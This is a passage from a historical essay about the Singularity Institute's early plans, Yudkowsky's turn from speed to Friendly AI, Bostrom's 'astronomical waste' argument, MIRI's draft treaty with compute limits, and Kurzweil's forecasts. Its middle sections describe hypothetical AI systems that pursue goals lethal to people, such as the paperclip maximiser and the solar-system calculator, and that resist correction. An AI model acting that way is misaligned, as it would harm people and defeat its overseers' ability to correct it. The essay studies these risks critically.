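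He did not object to profit in itself. He thought Singularitarians could found companies alongside the institute, for example to sell technical support for Flare, and he expected the leading people to become reasonably rich.

He looked to private foundations and wealthy individuals to fund the institute itself. He did not count on ordinary donors, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80 percent of their money from a few large ones. Foundations usually pay for particular projects, which might pull the work towards their own interests. If all else failed, he thought, they might fund an AI that taught children mathematics. Rich individuals could pay for whatever was most urgent, and only they could take the institute to its last stage. He hoped it would become the "charity of choice for every technomillionaire".

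In return, he proposed unusual openness. The institute would publish its accounts and staff salaries, and might let donors track how their gifts were spent. Staff who disagreed with the board could leave and take the open-source code with them.

The plan is just as detailed about persuasion. Yudkowsky estimated that an article needed at least a thousand real readers to produce one helpful singularitarian. He wanted introductory articles to leave out the most shocking ideas and direct interested readers to web pages that went further. He thought a scientific paper should mention every serious objection, but that a magazine article could not. Articles would instead follow a rule he called "invariance under the whole story", which meant that a reader who went on to learn everything should not feel lied to. A writer could therefore be vague about how superhuman minds would help people, but could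 not describe a mild future that he did not expect.

Similarly, he held that writers should appeal only to feelings they themselves relied on. They could present the hopes before the risks to help readers accept that the risks were necessary. But he thought it would be unethical to let readers become attached to the hope of Apotheosis and then use that attachment to persuade them that there were no risks, which he described as "taking advantage of what they want to believe".

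This is a better standard than most fundraisers set themselves. It rules out denying the risks, but it still allows a writer to make readers want Apotheosis before mentioning them. If Kunda is right that people who want a conclusion search for facts that favour it, those readers will not weigh the dangers evenly. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty. He wrote that the method could count either as misleading readers or as helping them judge costs and benefits correctly, depending on what the right answer was. But readers are still trying to find the right answer, so they cannot use it to check the method.

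The plan gave most people no say in the decision, although under globalism everyone would share in the outcome. Yudkowsky thought that, if possible, the project should perhaps reach the singularity without it becoming a matter of public policy. He also wanted the programmers to be ready to move abroad, or even underground, if a government banned AI.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky did not want to run the organisation he had designed, and in the plan he appealed for someone with the right personality to found it. He had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians' mailing list. In July 2000 they and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July, while *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the institute's Wikipedia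 article, has 22 July. The mission on the institute's tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to people as it improves.

On 1 September 2000, about five weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. He now thought that a private team could build the seed AI with fewer resources, perhaps without first creating an AI industry, and the institute no longer planned to develop it as open source. The new plan looked cheaper, but dropping open source undermined two parts of his original case. He had argued against venture capital partly because he thought only public code could develop fast enough, and he had relied on the engineers' freedom to leave with the code as a safeguard against a bad board.

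The tone also changed. That month a critic asked whether the group meant to work on machine intelligence or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky, who in January had been unsure of his budget to within a factor of ten, replied, "We're here to build the superintelligence," a line Atkins quoted in his own message. Yudkowsky added that debate was for choosing a course of action, and that the group's was the most promising available.

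In April 2001 the institute gained charitable status, which let American donors deduct their gifts from tax, though regular donation drives only began later. In a statement reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the institute described its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building and teaching the seed AI.

The institute launched its first big project, Flare, in July 2001. According to the copied Wikipedia article, it quietly shelved Flare within a year, after its analysts decided that inventing a new language for AI showed ignorance of the theory behind the problem. Timelines puts the official cancellation in 2003. Yudkowsky had recommended starting with Flare because it was the easiest and most conventional part of the plan, so its failure was a poor sign for the harder parts.

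### Testing the appeal

The plan gives most support to the premise about timing, one of the four that a funding appeal needs. Unlike Good, Yudkowsky named a deadline and said what would be lost by missing it. The deadline was specific enough to check, and nanotechnology of the kind he feared had not arrived by 2010, or by 2020, when his 95 percent range ended. This does not prove that the fear was foolish in 2000, but he was asking donors to hurry because of dates that were guesses based on other people's guesses.

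Money would plausibly help modestly, since programmers with salaries can work full time. The plan gives much less reason to believe that their work would produce a superintelligence. The dates were already slipping by January 2002, when Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: When Singularity?*, expected the singularity between 2005 and 2020, and most probably between 2008 and 2015, a range that extends well past his original target.

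His case for the recipient was largely criticism of everyone else. He thought that only one earlier program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, counted as an attempt at a whole artificial mind, and that outdated theories had crippled academic AI. If he was right, that was a reason not to fund the academics, but not yet a reason to fund a 20-year-old with no working program.

Yudkowsky was also open about his personal stake. He warned that he would soon have to work on AI only part time unless somebody paid him. He wrote that trying to save the world had freed him from the ordinary guilt of living in a rich country, and that he wanted his four living grandparents to survive until Apotheosis. Such interests can produce motivated reasoning, though many people with similar interests have been right.

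The claim that the outcome would be good had the weakest support. Yudkowsky argued mainly that a superintelligence was a better risk than a superweapon, because an intelligent mind can have a conscience and would not be blindly destructive. He thought superintelligent beings would probably be highly ethical, but did not know whether their ethics would include kindness to people. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, a guide for newcomers, Worley conceded that an AI built at the time would very probably turn out badly, but expected the danger to shrink within a few years because the same research would bring the singularity closer and make it safer.

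That is true only if work on safety keeps pace with work on ability, and none of the plan's four stages sets aside money for giving the AI good goals. Yudkowsky worried that nervous board members would meddle with the design by demanding safety rules. He preferred to leave the decision to whoever understood the machine best, because he thought such a person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". But an engineer can understand a machine well and still be wrong about what goals it will have, and Yudkowsky later came to think this danger outweighed the case for speed.

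## From speeding AI up to steering it, 2001 to 2008, and the later call for a ban

Yudkowsky gave up the case for speed in stages between the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000 and the end of 2002. The fullest account is a series of blog posts that Yudkowsky (2008) began publishing in mid-September 2008. He criticizes himself harshly in them, but he wrote them from memory about six years later and found his old writings too painful to reread.

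### Why he had expected a superintelligence to do right

Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs an argument he had first made as a teenager in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, and that possibility drops out of any expected-value calculation.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
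4. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it for them.

He also answered the objection that the machine might kill everybody. He argued that either killing everybody was right or nothing was right, in which case building the machine was not wrong. He was more confident that the machine would be right than that it would be kind to people. This makes sense of an odd passage in his writings of 2000, where he imagined people working towards a superintelligence certain to exterminate them.

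The argument fails because Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind clever enough to discover what is right must then do it. Some outcomes could really be better than others, and a machine could know this and still pursue something else.

The principle that intelligence does not fix goals later became known as the orthogonality thesis. In a statement that the economist Caplan (2016) reproduced and answered, Yudkowsky said that a mind can direct its intelligence towards any compact goal, since it can look for means to whatever end it has. He added that an AI could hurt people without hating them, because an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could use the atoms people are made of. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest too full of jargon to judge. In an earlier example from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical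 problem turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

A common reply is that such a clever machine would know what the person had meant. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued this in defence of his proposal for an AI that would learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky had said that such an AI would end up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's response that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a person. Hibbard was probably right about recognition, but a machine can know what people want without wanting it too, as the title of a later post, *The genie knows but doesn't care*, suggests. The designers would have to connect the machine's goals to its understanding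 before it could resist correction.

The orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligence could have bad goals. How likely that is depends on how its designers give it goals and how often their methods go wrong.

### Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the institute's first long treatment of the problem, appeared in June 2001. Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by how an AI behaves, not by any particular design. He ruled out safeguards that require the AI to stay weak or believe something false, because the AI would outgrow them.

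He divided the work into content, which means getting a particular decision right; acquisition, which means enabling the AI to learn what is right; and structure, which means building an AI that wants to learn it. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Programmers were nearly certain to make mistakes about content, but an AI that wanted to be Friendly would help correct them. His working model of content was what people choose for themselves, so the AI would avoid causing involuntary pain or death and would try to grant requests.

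Yudkowsky borrowed his standard of caution from engineering. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is being conservative if she assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge is being conservative if he assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He argued that designers of Friendly AI should likewise assume that the machine will go from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it will have advanced nanotechnology, and that they will get no chance to fix a fatal mistake. This answers the objection that such scenarios are improbable, since an engineer can prepare for a load without predicting that it will occur. But how much a donor should pay for that preparation still depends on how probable the scenarios are.

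Yudkowsky predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one. But he also noticed that faster computers work against the careful team, because building an AI then takes less skill, while making it Friendly takes about as much skill as before. He concluded that people should create Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough for any AI.

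Yudkowsky recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that before 2001 he had aimed to get any superintelligence as fast as possible, by whatever method looked as if it might work. He took up Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case his 1997 argument was wrong, and he still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

Yudkowsky had done something similar before. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he describes realising in about 1997 or 1998 that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity. He decided that AI therefore had to come first, rather than questioning his enthusiasm for new technology in general. This gave him a new reason to do what he had already planned. It is good evidence of motivated reasoning, because he kept his conclusion after losing his original reason for it. That doesn't make the argument for building AI before nanotechnology a bad one, but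 it explains why he examined it so little.

### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky's view changed in late 2002, when he worked out what his early designs would have done if anyone had built them. He decided, he wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, that he had to stop and admit he did not know how to build a safe AI. Until then he had argued that his approach was the best available. He now saw that even the best available project could kill everyone, because the problem's difficulty does not depend on the quality of rival projects.

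Yudkowsky recalled that admitting he was not ready to write code lost him status at once, because audiences and other researchers wanted to see code, or at least to hear that a team was ready to write some once it had funding. The reversal therefore went against his short-term interest as a fundraiser. That is some evidence that he meant it, but not strong evidence, since an organisation can also raise money for an unsolved problem. There is also evidence from before the 2008 posts. In a December 2004 email discussing what to tell investors, he already described his belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences as a mistake.

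Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the 2008 post on practical grounds. He expected that making AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on finishing the safety work first would probably lose the race. He also thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader answered that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. They can both be right, in which case a careful group cannot make the world safe by its own restraint, and somebody has to slow the others down.

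### Astronomical waste

While Yudkowsky was changing his mind about what a superintelligence would do, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was working out what a delay would cost. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the observation that stars are burning unused energy that an advanced civilisation could turn into worthwhile lives. He limits the estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and counts the human minds that computers built around its stars could simulate:

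10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ minds

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has roughly 3 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he gives a lower figure. If each star supported 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than 10 trillion lives. He says the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

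This looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Yudkowsky had counted the world's daily deaths as a harm of delay. On Bostrom's lower estimate, a donor who brought space settlement forward by one second would do more good than one who prevented all those deaths for 180,000 years.

Bostrom then points out that settlement might never happen at all. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *v* the value it produces per year, *T* the number of years for which the stars can support it, and *d* the delay in years. Then:

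expected value = *p* × *v* × (*T* − *d*)

Raising *p* by one percentage point adds about 0.01 × *v* × *T*, while a delay costs about *p* × *v* × *d*. The two balance when:

*d* = 0.01 × *T* ÷ *p*

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is only one billion and settlement is nearly certain, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. If the chance of settlement is one half, it is worth 20 million. Bostrom gives a figure of over 10 million years, without the algebra. Since nobody could realistically change the date of settlement by more than decades, he concludes that a utilitarian should focus on reducing existential risk rather than on changing the date.

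The value per year, *v*, drops out of the final equation, so the enormous number of lives lost per second does not affect the choice between speed and safety. That choice depends on how long the future could last. The number matters only when a donor compares funding speed or safety with funding something else, such as a hospital. The phrase "astronomical waste" has changed meaning accordingly. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* says writers now usually use it for the loss from failing to settle space, rather than the loss from settling it late.

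### What the argument assumes

Bostrom's conclusion depends on an impersonal view of value, on which a life that never begins counts as a loss. Many people hold a person-affecting view and object that nobody is worse off for never having existed. Bostrom reasons that, on their view, if no one now alive will benefit from settling space, extinction is bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He regards that as a very large disaster, but similar in scale to poverty and disease.

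The answer changes if a singularity or a cure for ageing might come soon enough to benefit people now alive. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 percent. A person-affecting donor then wants humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before today's people die, so she has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty of ageing. There is a 2026 attempt to calculate this trade-off for people now alive. A year's delay is about as bad as a 1 percent risk of extinction if only people already alive count, but only about as bad as a one-in-a-billion risk on the impersonal view, assuming a billion years ahead.

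The argument also depends on a vast future, and space settlement may be impossible. Even if it is possible, humanity may still face dangers. If humanity runs a 1 percent risk of extinction every century, however far it spreads, its expected future is about 10,000 years, and avoiding one percentage point of risk today is worth only about 100 years of delay. Discounting, or counting later benefits for less, has a similar effect. Bostrom says his conclusion would hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. At 1 percent a year, avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth roughly one year of delay, close to the figure for people already alive.

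For donors, the most doubtful assumption is that their money can lower the risk. Bostrom writes that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. As with Good's calculation, this applies equally to an effect that lowers the chance. Yudkowsky later said that his designs from 1996 to 2002 would have destroyed the world, even though he wanted to save it.

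### Protective technologies first

In an earlier paper, from 2002, Bostrom wrote more about what to fund. He recommended "differential technological development", which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For instance, researchers would develop vaccines and sensors before biological weapons spread, and defences against self-copying machines before many groups can build the machines. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the idea of favouring defence to the Mohists of ancient China, who taught threatened cities how to withstand attack in the hope of making wars of conquest impractical.

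The advice only works if people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, and AI is hard to classify. Bostrom counted superintelligence as protective. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help them handle nanotechnology, whereas early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had given the same reason in 2001 for building Friendly AI first.

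In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, and a year later he argued that safety matters far more than speed. The two positions are consistent only if an early superintelligence lowers the total risk. That is plausible if nanotechnological weapons will arrive soon and the AI is likely to be safe. But if the weapons are far off and the AI is dangerous, his 2003 argument implies that AI development should be slowed.

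Bostrom preferred changing the order of technologies to banning them because he thought no ban could completely stop a commercially valuable technology, at least if it needed no rare materials or large factories. Yudkowsky was more dismissive in 2001, when he called a ban on AI "implausible to the point of impossibility". Computers would keep getting cheaper, he wrote, until first a rogue state, then a faction and finally a lone hacker in a basement could build an AI.

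### The call for a ban

Yudkowsky now campaigns for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, although he earlier called such a ban impossible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every human being will die. They want governments to stop it from being built anywhere. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was formerly the Singularity Institute.

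The book's online supplement, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, contains sample text for such a ban. MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller version in November 2025, which begins as an agreement between the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would work mainly by limiting computation:

| What the agreement covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training that inspectors must approve and monitor | More than 10²² operations |
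| Further training of an existing model | Forbidden above 10²³ operations |
| Any training | Forbidden above 10²⁴ operations |
| Groups of chips that owners must move to monitored sites | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 |

These limits are strict. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, ten times the agreement's proposed maximum of 10²⁴. The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so an unmonitored group of that size would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴.

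The proposal relies on the exception Bostrom had left open, because advanced AI currently depends on a few large factories. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies TSMC's most important machines. The agreement also addresses the hacker in the basement by restricting research into more efficient chips and training methods. In 2001 Yudkowsky had argued that growing computing power makes AI easier to build but no easier to make safe, and concluded that careful people should hurry. MIRI accepts much the same premise but wants to stop that growth.

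A working ban would also answer Legg's objection, because nobody could beat a careful group to superintelligence if nobody were allowed to develop it. But this would depend on enforcement. If sanctions and other measures failed, member states could use cyberattacks or military force against facilities that were developing superintelligence. In 2002, Bostrom had defended pre-emptive force as a last resort in the case of nanotechnology. A government that did not share MIRI's estimate of the danger might see such an attack as an act of war.

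MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft soon. It calls the draft a starting point, written for a world whose leaders have already accepted the danger, and admits that it may contain foolish mistakes. In the annotations, MIRI also concedes that enforcement could become much harder if researchers found a kind of AI that needed fewer chips. The ban need not be permanent, because its aim is to gain time for research into safe designs. By the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*, assuming a future of a billion years, a century's pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million. But nearly everyone now alive would die before such a pause ended.

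The case for accepting that downside rests on the claim that the danger is close to certain, and Yudkowsky has not softened it. In a profile carried by DT Next, a reporter asked whether progress in examining the inner workings of AI models had changed his mind. He replied that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories, and compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had cast doubt on rocks falling off cliffs. But no one has yet observed a superintelligence, so his claim lacks the kind of evidence physicists have about falling rocks. Twenty-five years earlier, he was still hoping to build a superintelligence by 2005.

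## Kurzweil's forecasts and the charge of wishful prediction, 1999 to 2024

While the Singularity Institute was turning towards safety, Ray Kurzweil was telling a much larger audience when the singularity would arrive. Kurzweil, who had built systems that recognise text and speech, wrote for people who had never heard of Good or Vinge. He forecast human-level AI for 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and added a singularity in 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His critics made these dates their favourite example of wishful prediction.

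### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that any evolutionary process speeds up, because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Engineers design new computers using existing ones, and as computers become more useful, people spend more on improving them.

Kurzweil turned this into a small model in his 2001 essay. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the power they already have:

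*V* = *aW*

d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

Together these give ordinary exponential growth, in which computing improves by the same percentage every year. He then added total spending on computing, *N*, which also grows exponentially:

d*W*/d*t* = *bNV*

Now the percentage growth rate is *abN*, so it rises as spending rises. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential. It gets very steep but, unlike the growth in Solomonoff's equations, never reaches infinity in a finite time.

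His evidence was a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second each delivered for $1,000. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. The curve he fitted to the data was:

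log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

To predict a date for AI from this curve, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much in about 2023, and the computing power of 10 billion brains in about 2049. If the curve is right, an error of a factor of 100 in the brain estimate moves the date by only about six years.

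Kurzweil accepted that hardware was not enough. He thought the most promising way to get the software was to scan a brain and copy its design, and he expected tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to be doing the scanning by 2030. His 2029 forecast leaves a few years for this work after the hardware becomes cheap. He calculated that in 2045 a year's spending on computing, about a trillion dollars, would buy a billion times the power of all human brains.

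Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity rests on his judgment of how much computing power would transform human life, because nothing in the growth curve itself marks that year. He describes the singularity as the nearly vertical phase of growth, but how steep an exponential looks depends on the scale of the chart. Growth from 1 to 1,000 has the same shape as growth from 1,000 to a million. He concedes that the curve has no mathematical break, though he says unaided humans would experience one.

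### Exponentials and S-curves

Critics object that exponential growth always runs into a limit. Kurzweil himself gives the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run short of food and space. Such growth follows an S-curve. It is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off as it nears a ceiling.

A forecaster can learn almost nothing about an S-curve's ceiling from its early part. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The table compares unlimited growth with growth towards two different ceilings.

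| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 64.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 512,000 | 999 |

After four years the three figures differ by less than 2 percent, although one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other. Someone whose measurements were off by 5 percent could not tell which curve the data followed, and might forecast a million for year 20 when the true figure was 999. In this model, growth falls short of the exponential by roughly the share of the ceiling already reached, so a forecaster can't detect the ceiling until growth is a good part of the way there.

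Kurzweil agrees that every technology follows an S-curve. He predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide. But he thinks a new technology takes over each time the old one reaches its limits, so that a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. This had already happened four times in computing, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be next. He did not expect computing to approach the physical limits of matter and energy in this century.

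This reply is reasonable, but it extrapolates from four cases in which a successor turned up. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested the law by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. They found it hard to think of a plausible world in which technological civilisation had survived the past fifty years without computing following some such curve. The trend therefore looks robust as a description of computing.

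### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil's law did badly on the same test when treated as a law of all evolution. A meteor could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and a second Black Death could have delayed the Renaissance. Anyone who believes the law fixes the pace of such events has to reject a good deal of accepted biology and history. Armstrong and colleagues looked for evolutionary biologists or cosmologists who endorsed the law and found none.

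Kurzweil's case for the wider law is a list of milestones. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a major change took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years, as with the World Wide Web.

The chief objection is that the acceleration may come from how people choose the milestones. They know recent history in far more detail, so they divide it into smaller steps. The Web counts as a milestone, but nobody can say which innovations of 40,000 BC seemed just as important at the time. A historian in 1900 who chose events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years earlier would have drawn a curve that rose sharply in 1900.

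In his 2005 book, Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists of milestones that other people had compiled, most for other purposes, and they showed the same acceleration. This answers the suspicion that he had picked events to suit his theory, but not the objection about recent events, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date. The data on computing are much better evidence, since a calculation per second means the same in 1910 as in 2000.

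### How the forecasts have fared

To check Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and gave these in random order to nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They judged 27 percent true, 15 percent weakly true, 14 percent weakly false and 32 percent false, and could not classify the rest.

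A success rate of 42 percent is impressive for forecasts that were often quite specific. But assessments Kurzweil commissioned had given him 102 out of 108 (94 percent) and 127 out of 147 (86 percent). Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of computing deserves more trust than his judgment, because someone who grades his own forecasts so generously is not learning much from his mistakes.

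Some of the forecasts in the 2001 essay can also now be checked. A Nobel laureate on a panel had said that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a century at the 2001 rate of progress, but he expected that much progress in only 25 years, or by about 2026. Nobody has built such machines. He also expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s, which was only slightly early.

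Kurzweil's hardware forecast was much too optimistic. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, provide slightly less computing power than he estimated for one human brain. They cost about $500,000, which is about 600 times as much per calculation as he had forecast for 2023. His curve reached that price per calculation in about 2015. Inflation and the high price of data-centre chips explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

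The forecast for 2029 looks much better. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, quotes him as saying that by then AI will "do everything that any human being can do". By late 2026, AI systems converse fluently, write professional software and solve famous open problems in mathematics. They cannot yet do everything that people can, particularly in long, open-ended jobs and physical work, but the forecast, which looked wild in 1999, is now fairly ordinary. In a podcast summarised in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, Kurzweil said that people would not be convinced in 2026, and he kept 2029 as his date.

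If Kurzweil turns out to be right, it will be partly for different reasons than he gave. Hardware prices fell more slowly than he predicted, and developers compensated by buying enormous numbers of expensive chips. They trained large neural networks on text rather than copying the brain, an approach he had mentioned but thought less compelling. This does not refute his law, which allows for rising spending. But his charts make progress look independent of people's decisions, whereas recent progress depended on decisions to spend far more than $1,000. That supports the premise that money can change the date.

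Critics had also warned that no amount of hardware would help if AI needed new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguished goals that people reach by steady work from goals that need an insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of a goal that needs an insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was then more than 150 years old. AI has needed both new ideas, such as new network designs, and bigger machines, but the machines mattered more than many sceptics had expected.

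*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian summary, describes the steps Kurzweil now expects. In the late 2020s, he expects programs to imitate particular people from the messages, photographs and videos they leave behind. In the 2030s, tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers, and in the 2040s and 2050s people will redesign their bodies. He has been less consistent about the size of the change than about its date. He has spoken of multiplying human intelligence a billionfold by 2045, but told *The Guardian* it would be a millionfold.

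Reviewing the book for *The Spectator*, Honigmann compared its passages on Kurzweil's earlier predictions to a victory lap. Some celebration is fair for the 2029 forecast, but the 2045 forecast depends much more on nanotechnology and medicine, where his record is worse.

### Rescue just in time

Kurzweil has long said that he intends to live until the singularity, merge with AI and go on living indefinitely. He was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. To his critics, he seems to have chosen these dates to fit his own life expectancy.

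In 1993, Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made the charge against forecasters in general. Several of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared each predicted year with the year the forecaster would turn 70. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the two years matched in every case. Maes did not publish the comparison or keep the data.

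Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, tried to repeat it in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. Kelly's law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the forecaster's lifetime. He gathered all the singularity predictions he could find, and in half of them the forecaster would live to see it, assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

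That is a much weaker result than the one Brooks remembered. A 40-year-old who expects to reach 100 will satisfy Kelly's condition with any forecast less than 60 years away, whether or not fear of death influenced it. Kurzweil's 2045 fits the pattern if the assumed lifespan is 100 years, but is 27 years too late if it is 70. Kelly also offered an explanation that doesn't involve hope, which is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death and so set their predictions in the part of the future they can picture.

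Armstrong and Sotala ran a stricter test using 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 contained a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. If the law held, the dates for AI should have bunched around the dates of death, but only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, fell within five years of them. If the 55 had been spread evenly across the sixty years centred on the forecasters' deaths, about nine would have fallen that close.

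AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another check, using a later version of the same data. If forecasters based their predicted dates for AI on when they expected to die, a 30-year-old should predict a much longer wait than a 70-year-old. But the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

These tests count heavily against the claim that fear of death determines when people predict human-level AI, but they do not rule it out for predictions of uploading or the singularity. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not in itself save anybody's life, whereas the events Maes and Kelly looked at might. The tests would also miss a more general kind of wishful thinking, in which everyone who looks forward to AI predicts it ten years earlier than they otherwise would. To detect this, AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for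 society also expect it sooner.

Sceptics also measure the future by their own lives. In his scorecard of dated predictions, Brooks uses the label "NIML", for "Not In My Lifetime", which he defines as after 2049, and nobody treats this as evidence that he fears robots.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Good's 1962 guess of 1978 is at the near end of this range, and Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation of 2021 is at the far end. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern.

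A 20-year forecast is nearly ideal for anyone raising money, because it is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem urgent and far enough away that nobody will hold him to it during his career. But it can also have an innocent explanation. If AI has a constant 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is 20 years, and it is still 20 years a decade later if AI hasn't arrived. However, a forecaster can't reasonably keep the estimate at 5 percent as decades pass without AI.

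In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin revived the joke that superhuman AI is always twenty years away. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) compares it to fusion power and reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil, which he thought already covered nearly all the claims now in circulation. Kurzweil is a poor target for this complaint. He set his date of 2029 in 1999 and has never moved it, so it is now little more than two years away. By keeping the date fixed, he risks being proved wrong, which forecasters avoid if they always predict twenty years ahead.

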